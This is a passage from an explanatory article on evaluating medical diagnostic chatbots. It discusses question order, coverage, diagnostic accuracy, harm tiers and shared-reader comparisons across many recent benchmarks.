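| Wording of replies | Stored sentences | BLEU 33.1 | 80.9% |
| | Neural text generator | BLEU 51.6 | 43.0% |
| Record of what the user wants | TRADE | 48.6% correct | 22.4% |
| | SUMBT | 46.7% correct | 27.8% |
| Understanding of the user's sentence | BERT | 86.2 out of 100 | 80.9% |
| | MILU | 83.3 out of 100 | 77.6% |
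| Entire system | DAMD | 60.4% success | 48.5% |
| | TSCP | 45.3% success | 11.8% |

The single-turn scores put the first two pairs in the wrong order and the last two in the right one. The reversal in wording is the most dramatic, but some of it may come from BLEU's habit of counting words. The fall in TSCP's success rate is closer to the point. On single turns, it started each time from a correct record of the conversation so far, and in a live dialogue it had to build on its own output. (The two success rates use somewhat different definitions, so the size of the fall is only approximate.)

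In an example from Takanobu and colleagues, a system using SUMBT failed to register the price range that the user had asked for. Its next action was therefore wrong, the user kept asking for a postcode, and the conversation never recovered. The language models of 2026 are much stronger than these systems and would rarely get stuck on a postcode, but only a live test can show how they handle the errors they still make.

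### When order does matter

Doctors have good reasons for asking some questions before others. Urgent questions should come early because a consultation can end at any time. If the man with chest pain leaves after five questions, the chatbot that shuffles its ten questions has a 50% chance of not having asked about breathlessness. A score that ignores order and only measures coverage at the end of a full interview would miss that risk.

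A limit on the number of questions has a similar effect, since anything too far down the list goes unasked. In *Adaptive Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Field Recovery*, Gui, Zandi and colleagues (2026) let an interviewer ask 20 questions from a bank of 655 to find out ten yes-or-no facts about a psychiatric patient. They compared random questions, a fixed clinical order that put questions about safety near the start, and GPT-4o choosing each question based on the conversation so far. The fixed order did much better than random questions. GPT-4o did best, and its advantage was greatest with guarded patients who said little. The experiment used only four invented patients, and GPT-4o had a list of the facts still missing, which no interviewer has in a clinic. Still, it shows why it is hard to defend a fixed list, even a sensible one, as the right order for every patient.

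Some questions also make sense only after an earlier answer. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks built from the decision trees in clinical guidelines and textbooks. In one tree, a doctor must find out whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic before choosing the next examination. Models that asked in the order of the tree reached the right conclusion more often, even among interviews that eventually covered every necessary fact. Coverage was the best predictor of a correct conclusion, and order was generally second. This is a correlation, and a model that asks questions out of order may also reason badly about the answers. But the correlation persisted when the researchers showed the models the decision trees word for word.

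The same researchers found that asking a particular question first mattered much less in logic puzzles, where no question depends on another. They compared attempts in which the first question was useful with attempts in which only the second was. For 12 of 14 models, the share of attempts that gathered enough information to solve the puzzle differed by at most five percentage points between the two groups.

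Ling compared the effects of which facts a chatbot gathers and the order they come in, using diagnostic accuracy averaged over six successive points in interviews about medical cases. Useful facts raise this average more when they arrive early. The average was 34.3% with the facts DeepSeek V3.2 had found, in the order it found them. Putting the same facts in order of usefulness raised it to 43.7%. Replacing them with facts the model chose after seeing the whole case raised it to 70.3%. But reversing the order of these better facts, so that the most useful came last, cut it to 44.3%, cancelling nearly all of the gain from having them. Both improvements relied on hindsight, so they are better read as limits than as targets for a chatbot that doesn't yet know the answers.

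When a language model makes the diagnosis, the most informative fact isn't always best given first. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that an early laboratory result could prompt models to commit to an answer immediately, while a later one sometimes allowed them to correct themselves. Human doctors can also commit too early, but a chatbot's developer can instruct it to wait.

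These reasons justify a few rules about order, but they don't justify requiring a match at every turn. Suppose the only rule for the man with chest pain is to ask about breathlessness before diet. Half of the 3,628,800 possible orders of the ten questions follow that rule, but per-turn similarity gives full marks to only one order.

### Scoring only the order that doctors share

*MedConsultBench* puts this idea into practice. Qiao and colleagues took 35,792 real online consultations from 17 clinical departments in China and used a program to sort the doctors' questions into 100 types, such as onset, severity or medication history. For every pair of types that occurred in the same consultations, they kept an order as a rule if one type came before the other at least 80% of the time. If doctors split 60 to 40 on the order, a chatbot may ask in either order without penalty.

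The violation rate is

(rules the chatbot broke) ÷ (all rules)

A chatbot breaks a rule if it asks the later question without first asking the earlier one. On average, the chatbot that shuffles the doctor's ten questions would break half of the rules that apply to them. This seems fair, because it penalizes the chatbot for careless ordering while a separate coverage score can credit it for a complete interview. Real consultations had a violation rate of 0.013. Among the 19 language models tested, the rate ranged from 0.11 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.35 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

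The measure can make a short interview look orderly, because a chatbot that asks neither question in a pair breaks no rule. Under the published formula, a chatbot that asks nothing would have a perfect rate of zero. Qiao and colleagues report the worst possible rate, 1.00, for a dummy chatbot that only refuses to help, so they presumably treat that case separately. The 80% threshold also can't distinguish a necessary order from a habitual one. If most doctors ask about allergies just before they prescribe, that order becomes a rule even if asking earlier would do no harm.

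Qiao and colleagues also score the next question, but against a set of acceptable questions instead of a single one. They use the real consultations to estimate which types of question doctors are most likely to ask after a given sequence of types, and clinicians remove any they consider unacceptable. The chatbot's question counts as a hit if it belongs to one of the remaining types. The estimate works for any sequence of types, so it can be used to score a live interview that doesn't follow any real consultation.

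A set of acceptable questions makes a large difference to the shuffling chatbot. Suppose that three of the doctor's remaining questions are acceptable at each turn of the frozen test, or all of them once three or fewer are left. The expected number of matches rises from 2.93 to

3/10 + 3/9 + 3/8 + 3/7 + 3/6 + 3/5 + 3/4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6.29

That is 63% of the turns instead of 29%, but still well below 100%, even though all of the chatbot's questions are good.

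Real doctors' consultations also scored only 0.585 on this measure, meaning that more than four in ten of their questions fell outside the acceptable set. Gemini 3 Pro's 0.55 is well below the maximum of 1 but close to the doctors' score. The doctors may have scored low partly because the acceptable set depends only on the types of question already asked, not on the patient's answers. After a question about breathlessness, the acceptable next questions are the same whether the patient has no trouble with exertion or can no longer climb the stairs.

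## Why can a correct diagnosis hide a poor interview?

Diagnostic accuracy avoids the problems with wording and order because it scores only the final diagnosis, not the questions the chatbot asks. But this means a chatbot can miss most of what the patient had to say and still get a perfect score.

### Right answers without an interview

*The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured a floor and a ceiling for accuracy, as Liao and colleagues had done with their exam cases. Its test, MAQuE, has about 2,800 cases, most of them from licensing exams and medical journals. The patient, played by GPT-4o-mini, reveals at most three facts per answer and may speak vaguely, misremember when something began or get upset. The chatbot can ask questions for up to ten rounds. GPT-5 then makes the diagnosis from the conversation, whichever chatbot is being tested, so a chatbot can't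 make up for poor questions with good medical reasoning.

GPT-5 was right 40.4% of the time when it saw only the chief complaint and 85.2% of the time when it saw the full case. An interview could therefore add about 45 percentage points, and the share of that gain a chatbot achieved is

(accuracy − 40.4) ÷ (85.2 − 40.4)

GPT-4o's interviews led to an accuracy of 69.2%, so its share is 28.8 ÷ 44.8, or 64%. The table gives the share and coverage for all eleven chatbots, which date from 2024 and 2025.

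| Chatbot asking the questions | Accuracy | Share of the possible gain | Coverage | Questions per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 64% | 37% | 9.6 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 68.4% | 63% | 30% | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 60% | 29% | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.2% | 58% | 39% | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 55% | 32% | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 47% | 31% | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.4% | 40% | 26% | 7.6 |
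| Baichuan-M2-32B | 57.8% | 39% | 34% | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.5% | 34% | 23% | 5.1 |
| UltraMedical | 54.0% | 30% | 23% | 10.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 46.4% | 13% | 19% | 8.1 |

Raw percentages make the weaker interviewers look better than they are. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a model trained for medicine, asked each patient about eight questions, but those questions added only six points to what GPT-5 could score with none. Even for GPT-4o, 40.4 of the 69.2 points (58%) were available before the first question. Some of those points come from luck, because the chatbots saw a list of possible answers and GPT-5 presumably chose from the same list. With four options, a blind guess would be right a quarter of the time.

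No chatbot found more than 39% of the facts, and accuracy is a poor guide to which found the most. The top four are within three points of each other on accuracy, but their coverage ranges from 29% to 39%. Claude Sonnet 4 found the most facts but has the lowest accuracy of the four. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o-mini both asked the questions and made the diagnosis. When Gong and colleagues limited the patient to three facts per answer, its coverage fell from 51.3% to 43.8%, while its accuracy fell only from 57.6% to 56.8%.

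Low coverage isn't always a fault. One MAQuE patient is a 65-year-old farmer with a dry, painful lower lip. Gong and colleagues divide his case into 11 atomic facts, the smallest separate pieces of information. The correct diagnosis is actinic cheilitis, or sun damage to the lip. A chatbot that learned only that he farms, has had several skin cancers and doesn't lick his lips would have 27% coverage and most of what it needed. Full coverage is also impossible for many of the exam cases, because they contain 36 facts on average and ten answers of three facts each give only 30. Gong and colleagues reasonably worry that a chatbot that gathers little information will fail on the next similar patient, but coverage alone can't show which correct diagnoses were unsupported.

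Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, tried to identify correct diagnoses that were made too early. They revealed 1,050 published cases to a model one fact at a time, and after each fact the model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses. Three other AI models had marked the point at which the facts first ruled out all nine alternatives. Kimi-K2.6, a 2026 model, was right in 60.2% of cases, but it answered before that point in 49.6% and never answered in 5.3%. It answered at or after that point in the remaining 45.1%. Even if all of those later answers were right, the model must have been right too early in at least 15.1% of cases, which is a quarter of its correct diagnoses.

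Ruling out all nine alternatives is a strict standard, and some of those early answers were probably sensible judgments about the most likely disease. The models in this test also could not choose which fact came next.

### One result per conversation

A consultation may contain ten questions and dozens of facts, but for diagnostic accuracy it produces a single result, right or wrong. That is at most one bit of information about the chatbot, so it takes many consultations to learn much. If a chatbot's true accuracy is p and the test has n cases, the typical sampling error (the standard error) is

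√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For 100 cases at 70% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so a measured 70% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 61% to 79%. A second chatbot that scored 76% on another 100 cases might be no better. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases, and reducing it to one point takes 2,100. Testing both chatbots on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

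MAQuE is large enough to bring the standard error below one point, but GPT-4o's 0.8-point lead over GPT-5-Chat is still too small to distinguish from chance. Tests that need actors and specialists are usually much smaller. Tu and colleagues' study of AMIE used 159 scenarios, which would give a standard error of 3.6 points at 70% accuracy.

A record of the interview can reveal differences that accuracy scores miss. In *DIPSY*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026) had chatbots interview 345 simulated psychiatric patients. For each diagnosis a chatbot made, they checked how much of the required evidence it had collected. In the results below, GPT 5.6 Terra played the patients.

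| Chatbot | Accuracy | Patient answers per interview | Required evidence collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.9% | 8.4 | 69% |
| GPT 5.4 | 73.9% | 15.1 | 73% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.1% | 7.3 | 67% |

Each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 2.4 points, so the test can't reliably rank the three models. But GPT 5.4 asked about twice as many questions as Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a patient would notice that. The size of the difference depends partly on which model simulates the patient, since GPT 5.4's interviews shrank to 10.6 answers when Gemini 3.1 Pro played that role.

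A single result also doesn't show a developer what to fix. *MedRoundsQA* used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort 943 failed consultations by cause. In 40% of them, the chatbot had gathered enough evidence but hedged or suggested further tests in general terms. In 30%, it never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive, such as whether a patient with possible heart failure gets breathless lying down. In 9%, it never produced a usable diagnosis. All of these failures score zero, although a chatbot that hedges needs quite different training from one that asks the wrong questions.

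### Mistakes with very different costs

Chouayfati and colleagues list the questions asked in the two headache interviews in *MTDiag*. The patient has giant cell arteritis. In one interview, the chatbot asks about a tender scalp, jaw pain when chewing and changes in vision. The patient has all three, and the chatbot makes the right diagnosis. In the other, the chatbot asks about stress, screen time, drinking enough water and family history, and it diagnoses a tension headache.

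The second chatbot loses one point, the same as it would for calling a migraine a tension headache. But untreated giant cell arteritis can permanently blind a person in both eyes, and a patient who is told they have a tension headache has little reason to hurry to a doctor.

Accuracy counts every error equally, which is a particular problem when the dangerous disease is rare. Suppose that 95 of 100 headache patients have a tension headache and five have giant cell arteritis. A chatbot that tells everyone they have a tension headache is 95% accurate but misses all five emergencies. A more cautious chatbot that catches all five, but wrongly suspects arteritis in 20 of the others, is only 80% accurate. Most doctors would prefer the second chatbot, because missed arteritis can cause blindness, which is far worse than a needless blood test.

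Chouayfati and colleagues propose a harm index that sorts errors into three tiers. Tier 1 is direct harm, when the chatbot recommends a treatment that is unsafe for the patient's actual disease. Tier 2 is delay, when the chatbot diagnoses something minor in a patient with an urgent condition, as in the second headache interview. Tier 3 is the omission of critical advice. Only Tier 2 requires a wrong diagnosis, so a chatbot can name the right disease and still recommend a dangerous drug or forget a vital warning. The tiers have no weights, so a tester would still have to decide how many missing warnings are as bad as one missed emergency.

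Testers also want to identify how the second chatbot went wrong. A program matches each of its questions to a symptom in the Unified Medical Language System, a database that links medical vocabularies, and looks up which diseases cause that symptom. If all the questions concern a single wrong diagnosis, the program reports anchoring bias, which means asking only about things that would confirm a first guess. In the second interview, the questions fit migraine or tension headache, and none of them tests for arteritis. The program reports premature closure if the chatbot makes a diagnosis before asking about enough of that disease's symptoms. Common symptoms count for more than rare ones. Medicine has no accepted threshold for "enough", so testers have to choose one.

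The first interview shows a gap in the rule for anchoring bias. A tender scalp, jaw pain and changes in vision are all typical of giant cell arteritis, so the first chatbot may have pursued a single diagnosis too. The rule doesn't label it as anchored because that diagnosis was right, so a rule meant to judge the questions still depends partly on the diagnosis. Chouayfati and colleagues have not yet tested any chatbots with these measures, so it is also unclear how often the program's ratings would match those of a doctor reading the same transcript.

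### Patients without one correct diagnosis

Many real consultations end without a diagnosis to compare a chatbot's answer with. *Symptoms as the main problem* (Rosendal, Carlsen and Rask, 2016) surveyed Danish general practice in 2008 and 2009. Of 2,286 adults who had seen their doctor about a health problem, 796 (34.8%) left with only a symptom recorded, such as a cough or tiredness. In Finland, *Symptomatic diagnoses in primary care* (Lehto, Kauppila and colleagues, 2024) found symptom codes in only 13.5% of 503,001 visits.

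Much of that gap comes from how the two countries classify problems. The Danish system counts back pain as a symptom, for example, while the Finnish one gives it a diagnostic code. Lehto and colleagues also think their figure is too low, partly because it leaves out the nearly 10% of visits for which the doctor entered no code. The problem also occurs in emergency departments, where at least 37% of patients sent home leave with a symptom as their diagnosis, according to an estimate cited in *Emergency Medicine Resident Perceptions About the Need for Increased Training*.

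A doctor is often right not to name a disease. According to *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, most symptoms in primary care go away within three months, and a third may never have an explanation. *Course of psychological symptoms and the initial management strategies in general practice* followed 14,633 episodes in the Netherlands that began with a psychological symptom and no diagnosed disorder. Of these, 77.5% were transient and 7.8% developed into a psychiatric condition. A chatbot that gave all these patients a psychiatric diagnosis at the first visit would have been wrong about most of them.

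Test sets contain few such patients, because without a recorded diagnosis a program has nothing to compare the chatbot's answer with. When Chouayfati and colleagues prepared records from a Boston emergency department, they dropped 60,862 of 135,623 remaining visits by patients who had gone home, because those visits had no usable diagnosis code. Codes can also be missing for clerical reasons. Among patients admitted to hospital, they kept only those whose final diagnosis matched one the emergency doctors had already made. They did this to be fair to the chatbot, but acknowledge that it may bias the test in its favour. Shin and colleagues' psychiatric patients are even more clear-cut, since each fully meets the criteria for a single disorder.

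Accuracy figures come mostly from patients whose cases have a correct answer, and a chatbot that always commits to a diagnosis does well on them. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 500 MedQA questions and gave the questions to five leading models. The models still picked one of the wrong options 55–81% of the time, depending on the model. They may have learned this habit from exams, which train people to pick something. Instructions that stressed safety reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

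Other patients have more than one correct diagnosis. *CLIMB* (2026) tests chatbots on people with two conditions, and a score that accepts either condition would hide a failure to find the other. *MTDiag* also lists secondary diagnoses, but partly to grade more leniently. If a chatbot misses the main diagnosis but names a secondary one, the answer counts as clinically consistent instead of wrong.

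### Everything after the diagnosis

Suppose two chatbots both correctly tell the 61-year-old man with chest pain that he has reflux. Only one adds that he should get help at once if the pain starts to come on with exertion or spreads to his arm. Both score 100%, although that warning could have protected him if the diagnosis had been wrong.

Doctors call such advice safety netting. *How is diagnostic uncertainty communicated and managed in real world primary care* analysed recordings from seven British practices and treated safety netting as one of the things doctors do when they aren't yet sure what is wrong. It matters most for the patients whom accuracy tests tend to leave out.

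A chatbot also has to judge how urgent the problem is. Chouayfati and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, underestimated the urgency of up to 52% of emergencies. Sometimes the best reply is a question or a referral. Handler and colleagues gave their five models 861 open-ended questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations. On average, 30% of the answers were inappropriate because the model should have asked for more information, sent the person to a doctor or declined to answer.

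Patients also need to understand what they hear, and a diagnosis doesn't guarantee that. In Rosendal and colleagues' survey, 28.6% of patients who received a specific diagnosis rated their doctor's explanation of tests and treatment below "very good", compared with 35.9% of those with only a symptom.

Even broader tests can leave out this part of the consultation. MAQuE includes scores for clarity and empathy, and chatbots with similar accuracy differ widely on them. GPT-5-Chat got 0.46 out of 1 for empathy and Claude Sonnet 4 got 0.77. But the chatbots were instructed not to offer any diagnosis or treatment advice, so these scores cover only how they asked their questions.

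### The case for scoring outcomes

People consult a doctor largely to find out what is wrong with them, so a thorough, kind interview that ends in the wrong diagnosis may leave them worse off than a brusque one that ends in the right one. Shin and colleagues found that in 30% of interviews, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, reached a wrong diagnosis that its evidence seemed to support. A score based only on whether the chatbot had gathered support for its conclusion would have missed these errors.

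Luck also averages out over many cases. A chatbot that guesses from the chief complaint may be right about any one patient, but it would score about 40% on MAQuE, with almost no chance of reaching GPT-4o's 69%. Feng and colleagues show that a habit of guessing can greatly lower accuracy. When they let DeepSeek-V4-Flash reason at length before each decision, it answered too early in 97.3% of cases, up from 24.6%, and the accuracy of its answers fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. In another experiment, they took the cases each model had answered too early and made it wait for sufficient evidence, which raised accuracy on those cases by 30 to 48 points, depending on the model. Shin and colleagues likewise found that correct diagnoses supported by too little evidence were relatively uncommon.

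Another argument for outcome scores is that nobody knows what the best interview looks like. Any score for the questions depends on somebody's idea of good questioning, and a chatbot may find a better way. When Gong and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to work through the things a doctor would normally ask about, such as symptoms, medical history and examination results, their relevance score for its questions rose from 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1, but its accuracy fell from 51.4% to 48.6%.

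These arguments are convincing when the aim is to compare chatbots' diagnostic skill over many varied cases and guessing from the chief complaint scores badly. Test designers can make guessing score badly, for example by including both the man with reflux and a man who opens with the same words but has a narrowed artery. Unless it is lucky, a chatbot then has to ask a question that distinguishes the two men to diagnose both correctly. The cases also need to be new to the chatbot, since Chouayfati and colleagues warn that models have probably seen some of their published case reports in training.

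The defence is much weaker if the test is small, if it consists mostly of common diseases that are obvious from the patient's opening description, or if a missed emergency counts no more than confusing two kinds of headache. It also doesn't apply to individual consultations. An average accuracy of 90% doesn't show whether the chatbot asked a particular patient about jaw pain, and a doctor taking over the case would have to read the transcript to find out.

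## Does a diagnosis score measure the questions or the reasoning after them?

In most live tests, the same chatbot asks the questions and makes the diagnosis, so its accuracy depends on both skills and doesn't show how much each contributed. A model with strong medical reasoning can name the disease from an incomplete history, while one with weaker reasoning can ask excellent questions but misinterpret the answers.

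Long, Bao and Wei (2026), in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, tested ten models on 1,000 simulated cases and found both patterns. The GPT-5 models diagnosed relatively well with low coverage. The older Qwen2.5 models had high coverage but diagnosed less well. The larger Qwen2.5 models diagnosed better than the smaller ones but gathered hardly any more of the facts.

### How two chatbots can swap places

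Suppose two chatbots interview the same 100 patients. Chatbot A gets a full history from 60 of them and a thin one from the other 40. Chatbot B asks better questions and gets a full history from 80. But A reasons better. It makes the right diagnosis from 90% of its full histories and 40% of its thin ones, compared with 60% and 20% for B. Their accuracy scores are

A: 0.9 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 70%

B: 0.6 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 52%

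Now give all of the histories to a third model, which is right for 75% of full histories and 30% of thin ones.

A: 0.75 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 57%

B: 0.75 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 66%

Chatbot A led by 18 points and now trails by 9, although no question or answer has changed. The third model is a shared diagnostic reader, a fixed model that diagnoses from the history each chatbot elicited, so only the histories differ.

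In MAQuE, Gong and colleagues had GPT-5 make the diagnosis after other models had asked the questions. *ALFA* (2025) had earlier used Llama 3.1 8B both to decide when to stop asking and to make the diagnosis, so that only the model writing the questions changed. Gong and colleagues also had different models diagnose from the same set of conversations. Models with similar diagnostic ability differed widely in how well they asked questions, and some medical models that diagnosed well were poor interviewers.

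### Eight chatbots and one reader

Unlike these experiments, *MedDDC-Eval* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, July 2026) directly measured how much a chatbot's score depends on which model reads the patient history it collects. The researchers built 170 simulated consultations in Chinese, 100 from hospital records and 70 from online consultations, and had eight chatbots interview the patients. Each chatbot's underlying model made a diagnosis from its own interview. The researchers then gave the same interviews and instructions to DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024.

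Many of the patients had more than one recorded diagnosis, so the researchers reported an F1 score instead of plain accuracy:

F1 = 2 × correct diagnoses ÷ (diagnoses named + diagnoses recorded)

If a chatbot names four diseases for a patient who has only one of them, it scores 2 × 1 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.40. The researchers added up the counts over all cases before dividing, and averaged the results of five runs.

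| Chatbot asking the questions | Hospital cases: own diagnosis | Hospital cases: shared reader | Online cases: own diagnosis | Online cases: shared reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with extra training | 40.4 | 44.6 | 36.5 | 41.8 |
| GLM-5 | 33.9 | 38.0 | 30.5 | 34.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.2 | 36.3 | 30.9 | 35.5 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-70B | 33.0 | 37.7 | 32.4 | 37.2 |
| Llama-3-70B-UltraMedical | 29.2 | 31.4 | 20.8 | 39.5 |
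| Qwen3-32B | 26.5 | 33.1 | 29.6 | 39.8 |
| Doctor-R1 | 24.9 | 31.5 | 27.8 | 37.4 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 16.6 | 32.3 | 14.5 | 33.5 |

(The extra training was the researchers' own, on separate cases.)

Every score rose, by between 2.2 and 19.0 points, when a shared reader made the diagnoses instead of the chatbots themselves. Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight chatbots, 5 reversed order on the hospital cases and 10 on the online cases. UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3, trailed GPT-5.4 by 10 points on the online cases when each made its own diagnosis, but led by 4 points with the shared reader.

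The shifts are more convincing than the reversals. Several of the reversed pairs were nearly tied with one reader or both. GPT-5.4 led HuatuoGPT by only 0.2 points on the hospital cases before falling 1.4 points behind. With only 70 online cases, the size of even a clear gap is uncertain. The trained Qwen model's 6.3-point lead over GPT-5.4 on those cases has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 11.1 points. But Baichuan-M2's 19-point gain is far too large to be explained by a near tie, and it shows that the model's own diagnosis score reflected the contents of its interviews very poorly.

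### Scoring the questions separately

Zhang and colleagues use the F1 score from the shared reader as their diagnosis score. They also score each chatbot on what it asked (the trajectory score) and how soon it asked (the efficiency score).

The trajectory score is also an F1 score, and it compares the chatbot's questions with a list written by fifteen medical annotators. Wording and order don't affect the score. The annotators rated each possible question on a three-level scale and kept only the most important, typically eight per case. If the patient volunteers an answer before the chatbot asks, a program removes that question from the list for that conversation.

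A chatbot could inflate such a score by asking the same thing twice, so the program matches questions one-to-one. A language model first identifies possible matches between the chatbot's questions and those on the list. The program then selects as many of these matches as it can without using any question twice.

Suppose the list for the 61-year-old man with chest pain has four items: breathlessness on exertion, heart disease in the family, what relieves the pain and whether it spreads to his arm. A chatbot asks whether he gets breathless when he exercises, whether he gets short of breath on the stairs and whether his relatives have had heart trouble. Both questions about breath fit the first item, but only one can be paired with it. The chatbot therefore has two matches from three questions, and its score is 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 4) = 0.57. If the repeated question counted too, the score would be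 0.86.

The matching is less strict for questions that combine several points. The annotators sometimes kept related questions as a single item, and a chatbot that asks about one part can get credit for the whole item.

Efficiency is based on the weighted average of the turns at which matches came. A match at turn t has a weight of e^(−0.15 × (t − 1)), so earlier matches count for more. An average of 2 or lower scores 1, an average of 5 scores 0.6 and an average of 8 scores 0.3. The score is then reduced by up to 30% for turns that matched nothing. If a chatbot had matches at turns 1, 2 and 5 and gave its summary at turn 6, its weighted average would be 2.27, which scores 0.94. Half of its turns matched nothing, which lowers the score by 15% to 0.80.

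A chatbot can score well on efficiency by asking one useful question and stopping, so the efficiency score means little unless the diagnosis and trajectory scores are already good. Efficiency makes up only 10% of the total score, while diagnosis makes up 50% and trajectory 40%.

Across individual interviews, how many of the important questions a chatbot asked was only weakly related to whether the reader found the disease. The correlation between the trajectory and diagnosis scores was 0.147 on the hospital cases and 0.101 on the online cases. Squaring these correlations shows that differences in one score account for only about 2% and 1% of the variation in the other.

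The researchers also counted how often a chatbot scored high on one measure and low on the other for the same case. Of 800 combinations of hospital case and chatbot, 71 were in the top third for trajectory and the bottom third for diagnosis, and 76 were the reverse. If the scores were unrelated, each group would have just under 90.

Noise may partly explain why these correlations are weak. Most patients have only one or two recorded diagnoses, so a single case gives a crude diagnosis score even after five runs. Averaging over all the cases for each chatbot raises the correlations to 0.57 and 0.30, but with only eight chatbots those figures are very uncertain. Neither score can substitute for the other, at least for a single patient.

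### Giving the chatbot all the facts

The opposite control tests the same model twice, once with the information from its own interview and once with the complete case. If the model misdiagnoses the complete case, better questions alone would not have led it to the correct diagnosis.

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) used exam questions to compare models' accuracy with full and partial case information. GPT-3.5 answered 55.8% correctly from the full case and 45.6% from only the patient's age, sex and chief complaint. When it started with the same partial information but could also ask questions, its accuracy fell to 42.2%. Across all the models tested, the option to ask questions lowered accuracy by an average of 11.3% relative to answering from the same initial information, and in most cases the models didn't ask any.

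GPT-3.5's questions were more useful than its score suggests. When Li and colleagues removed the repeated questions from its finished interviews and rewrote the rest as a paragraph, its accuracy rose by 5.7 points, to above its level without an interview. The model had obtained useful facts but could not use them well when they were presented as a dialogue. A more elaborate system, which rated its own confidence several times before deciding whether to ask more, closed 51.2% of the accuracy gap between having only the opening of the case and having all of it.

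*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on 2,000 cases, using a test called CRAFT-MD. The table's first four columns show accuracy on questions with four answer options. For the last column, dermatologists read 45 conversations about skin diseases for each model and judged whether the model had gathered all the relevant history.

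| Model | Full case | Opening only | Own interview | Interview rewritten as a summary | Complete history (skin cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 52.0% | 62.7% | 66.9% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7% | 43.5% | 46.7% | 50.7% | 31% |
| Mistral-v2-7B | 63.7% | 44.8% | 42.6% | 51.3% | 9% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 39.5% | 30.4% | 31.9% | 33.5% | 51% |

GPT-4's score fell by 19.3 points when it had to conduct the interview itself. Rewriting the interview as a summary recovered 4.2 of those points, which suggests that about a fifth of the loss came from the dialogue format. Much of the rest probably came from facts GPT-4 never obtained. Mistral did worse after asking questions than without asking any, but its score rose by almost nine points when its interviews were summarized.

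LLaMA-2 took a complete history more often than GPT-3.5 but was much less accurate, even with the full case. Anyone who judged their interviews by accuracy would probably pick the wrong one. (The accuracy figures cover 12 specialties and the dermatologists' ratings only one, so the comparison is rough.)

These models are long out of date, and even then summaries did not consistently help. When Johri and colleagues removed the answer options, GPT-4 scored 26.4% from its interviews and 27.2% from the summaries, a difference that was not statistically significant.

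The full case and the interview also differ in their language, not just in which facts are available. All of the written cases contained technical medical terms, but the simulated patient used them in only 7% of conversations. A model that works from an interview therefore has to interpret the patient's everyday language as well as ask for the facts. *MedRoundsQA* partly checks for this problem by testing models on the original exam text, on a structured record of the same facts, and in live interviews.

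### When the patient has two diseases

Testing a model with full information shows how much accuracy it loses when it has to interview the patient, but not whether better questions would help it. *CLIMB* (September 2026) tests this by swapping both the questions and the model that reads the answers. Its simulated patients have one to four diseases, and a chatbot gets credit only if it names all of them and no others.

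Even for patients with one disease, the models failed in different ways. In one of the two sets of cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash diagnosed 76% of these patients correctly when it had the full record but only 22% when it had to interview them. GPT-5.6 scored 30% with the full record and 27% with the interview. The interview was clearly Gemini's main problem, whereas GPT-5.6 did badly even with all the information in front of it.

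The researchers then studied GPT-5.6 in more detail on 336 patients with respiratory diseases, half with one disease and half with two. The model could ask up to 20 questions from a menu of 49, and a program answered from the patient's record. For comparison, they trained a decision tree, a simple program that chose each question from the same menu based on the answers so far. They also trained a statistical classifier to act as a shared reader.

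| Who asked the questions | Who made the diagnosis | One disease | Two diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6, from a list of the answers | 32.7% | 13.7% |
| Decision tree | GPT-5.6, from a list of the answers | 47.0% | 23.2% |
| Nobody (full record) | GPT-5.6 | 42.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | Classifier | 73.8% | 45.8% |
| Decision tree | Classifier | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| Nobody (full record) | Classifier | 85.7% | 78.6% |

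GPT-5.6 missed useful evidence and made poor use of what it collected. For patients with two diseases, the classifier scored 27 points higher with the answers to the tree's questions than with the answers to GPT-5.6's. GPT-5.6 nearly always asked all 20 questions, while the tree asked 7.5 on average. Over the number of questions the tree asked, its questions each provided about 0.53 bits of information, twice as much as GPT-5.6's. When the classifier used the answers GPT-5.6 had collected, it scored 32 points higher than GPT-5.6 did. Even with the full record, GPT-5.6 scored only 26.2%. One reason is that it often named too many diseases, listing two or more in 42% of its interviews with patients who had only one.

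The tree and the classifier had a large advantage because they were trained on thousands of artificial patients produced by the same program as the test cases. GPT-5.6 had only general medical knowledge, and its extended reasoning was switched off. The table therefore doesn't show that a simple classifier is a better doctor, but it does indicate that GPT-5.6 would need to improve both its questions and its reasoning after them. Its original score of 17.3% for patients with two diseases could not have shown this.

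### Is one reader fair to every chatbot?

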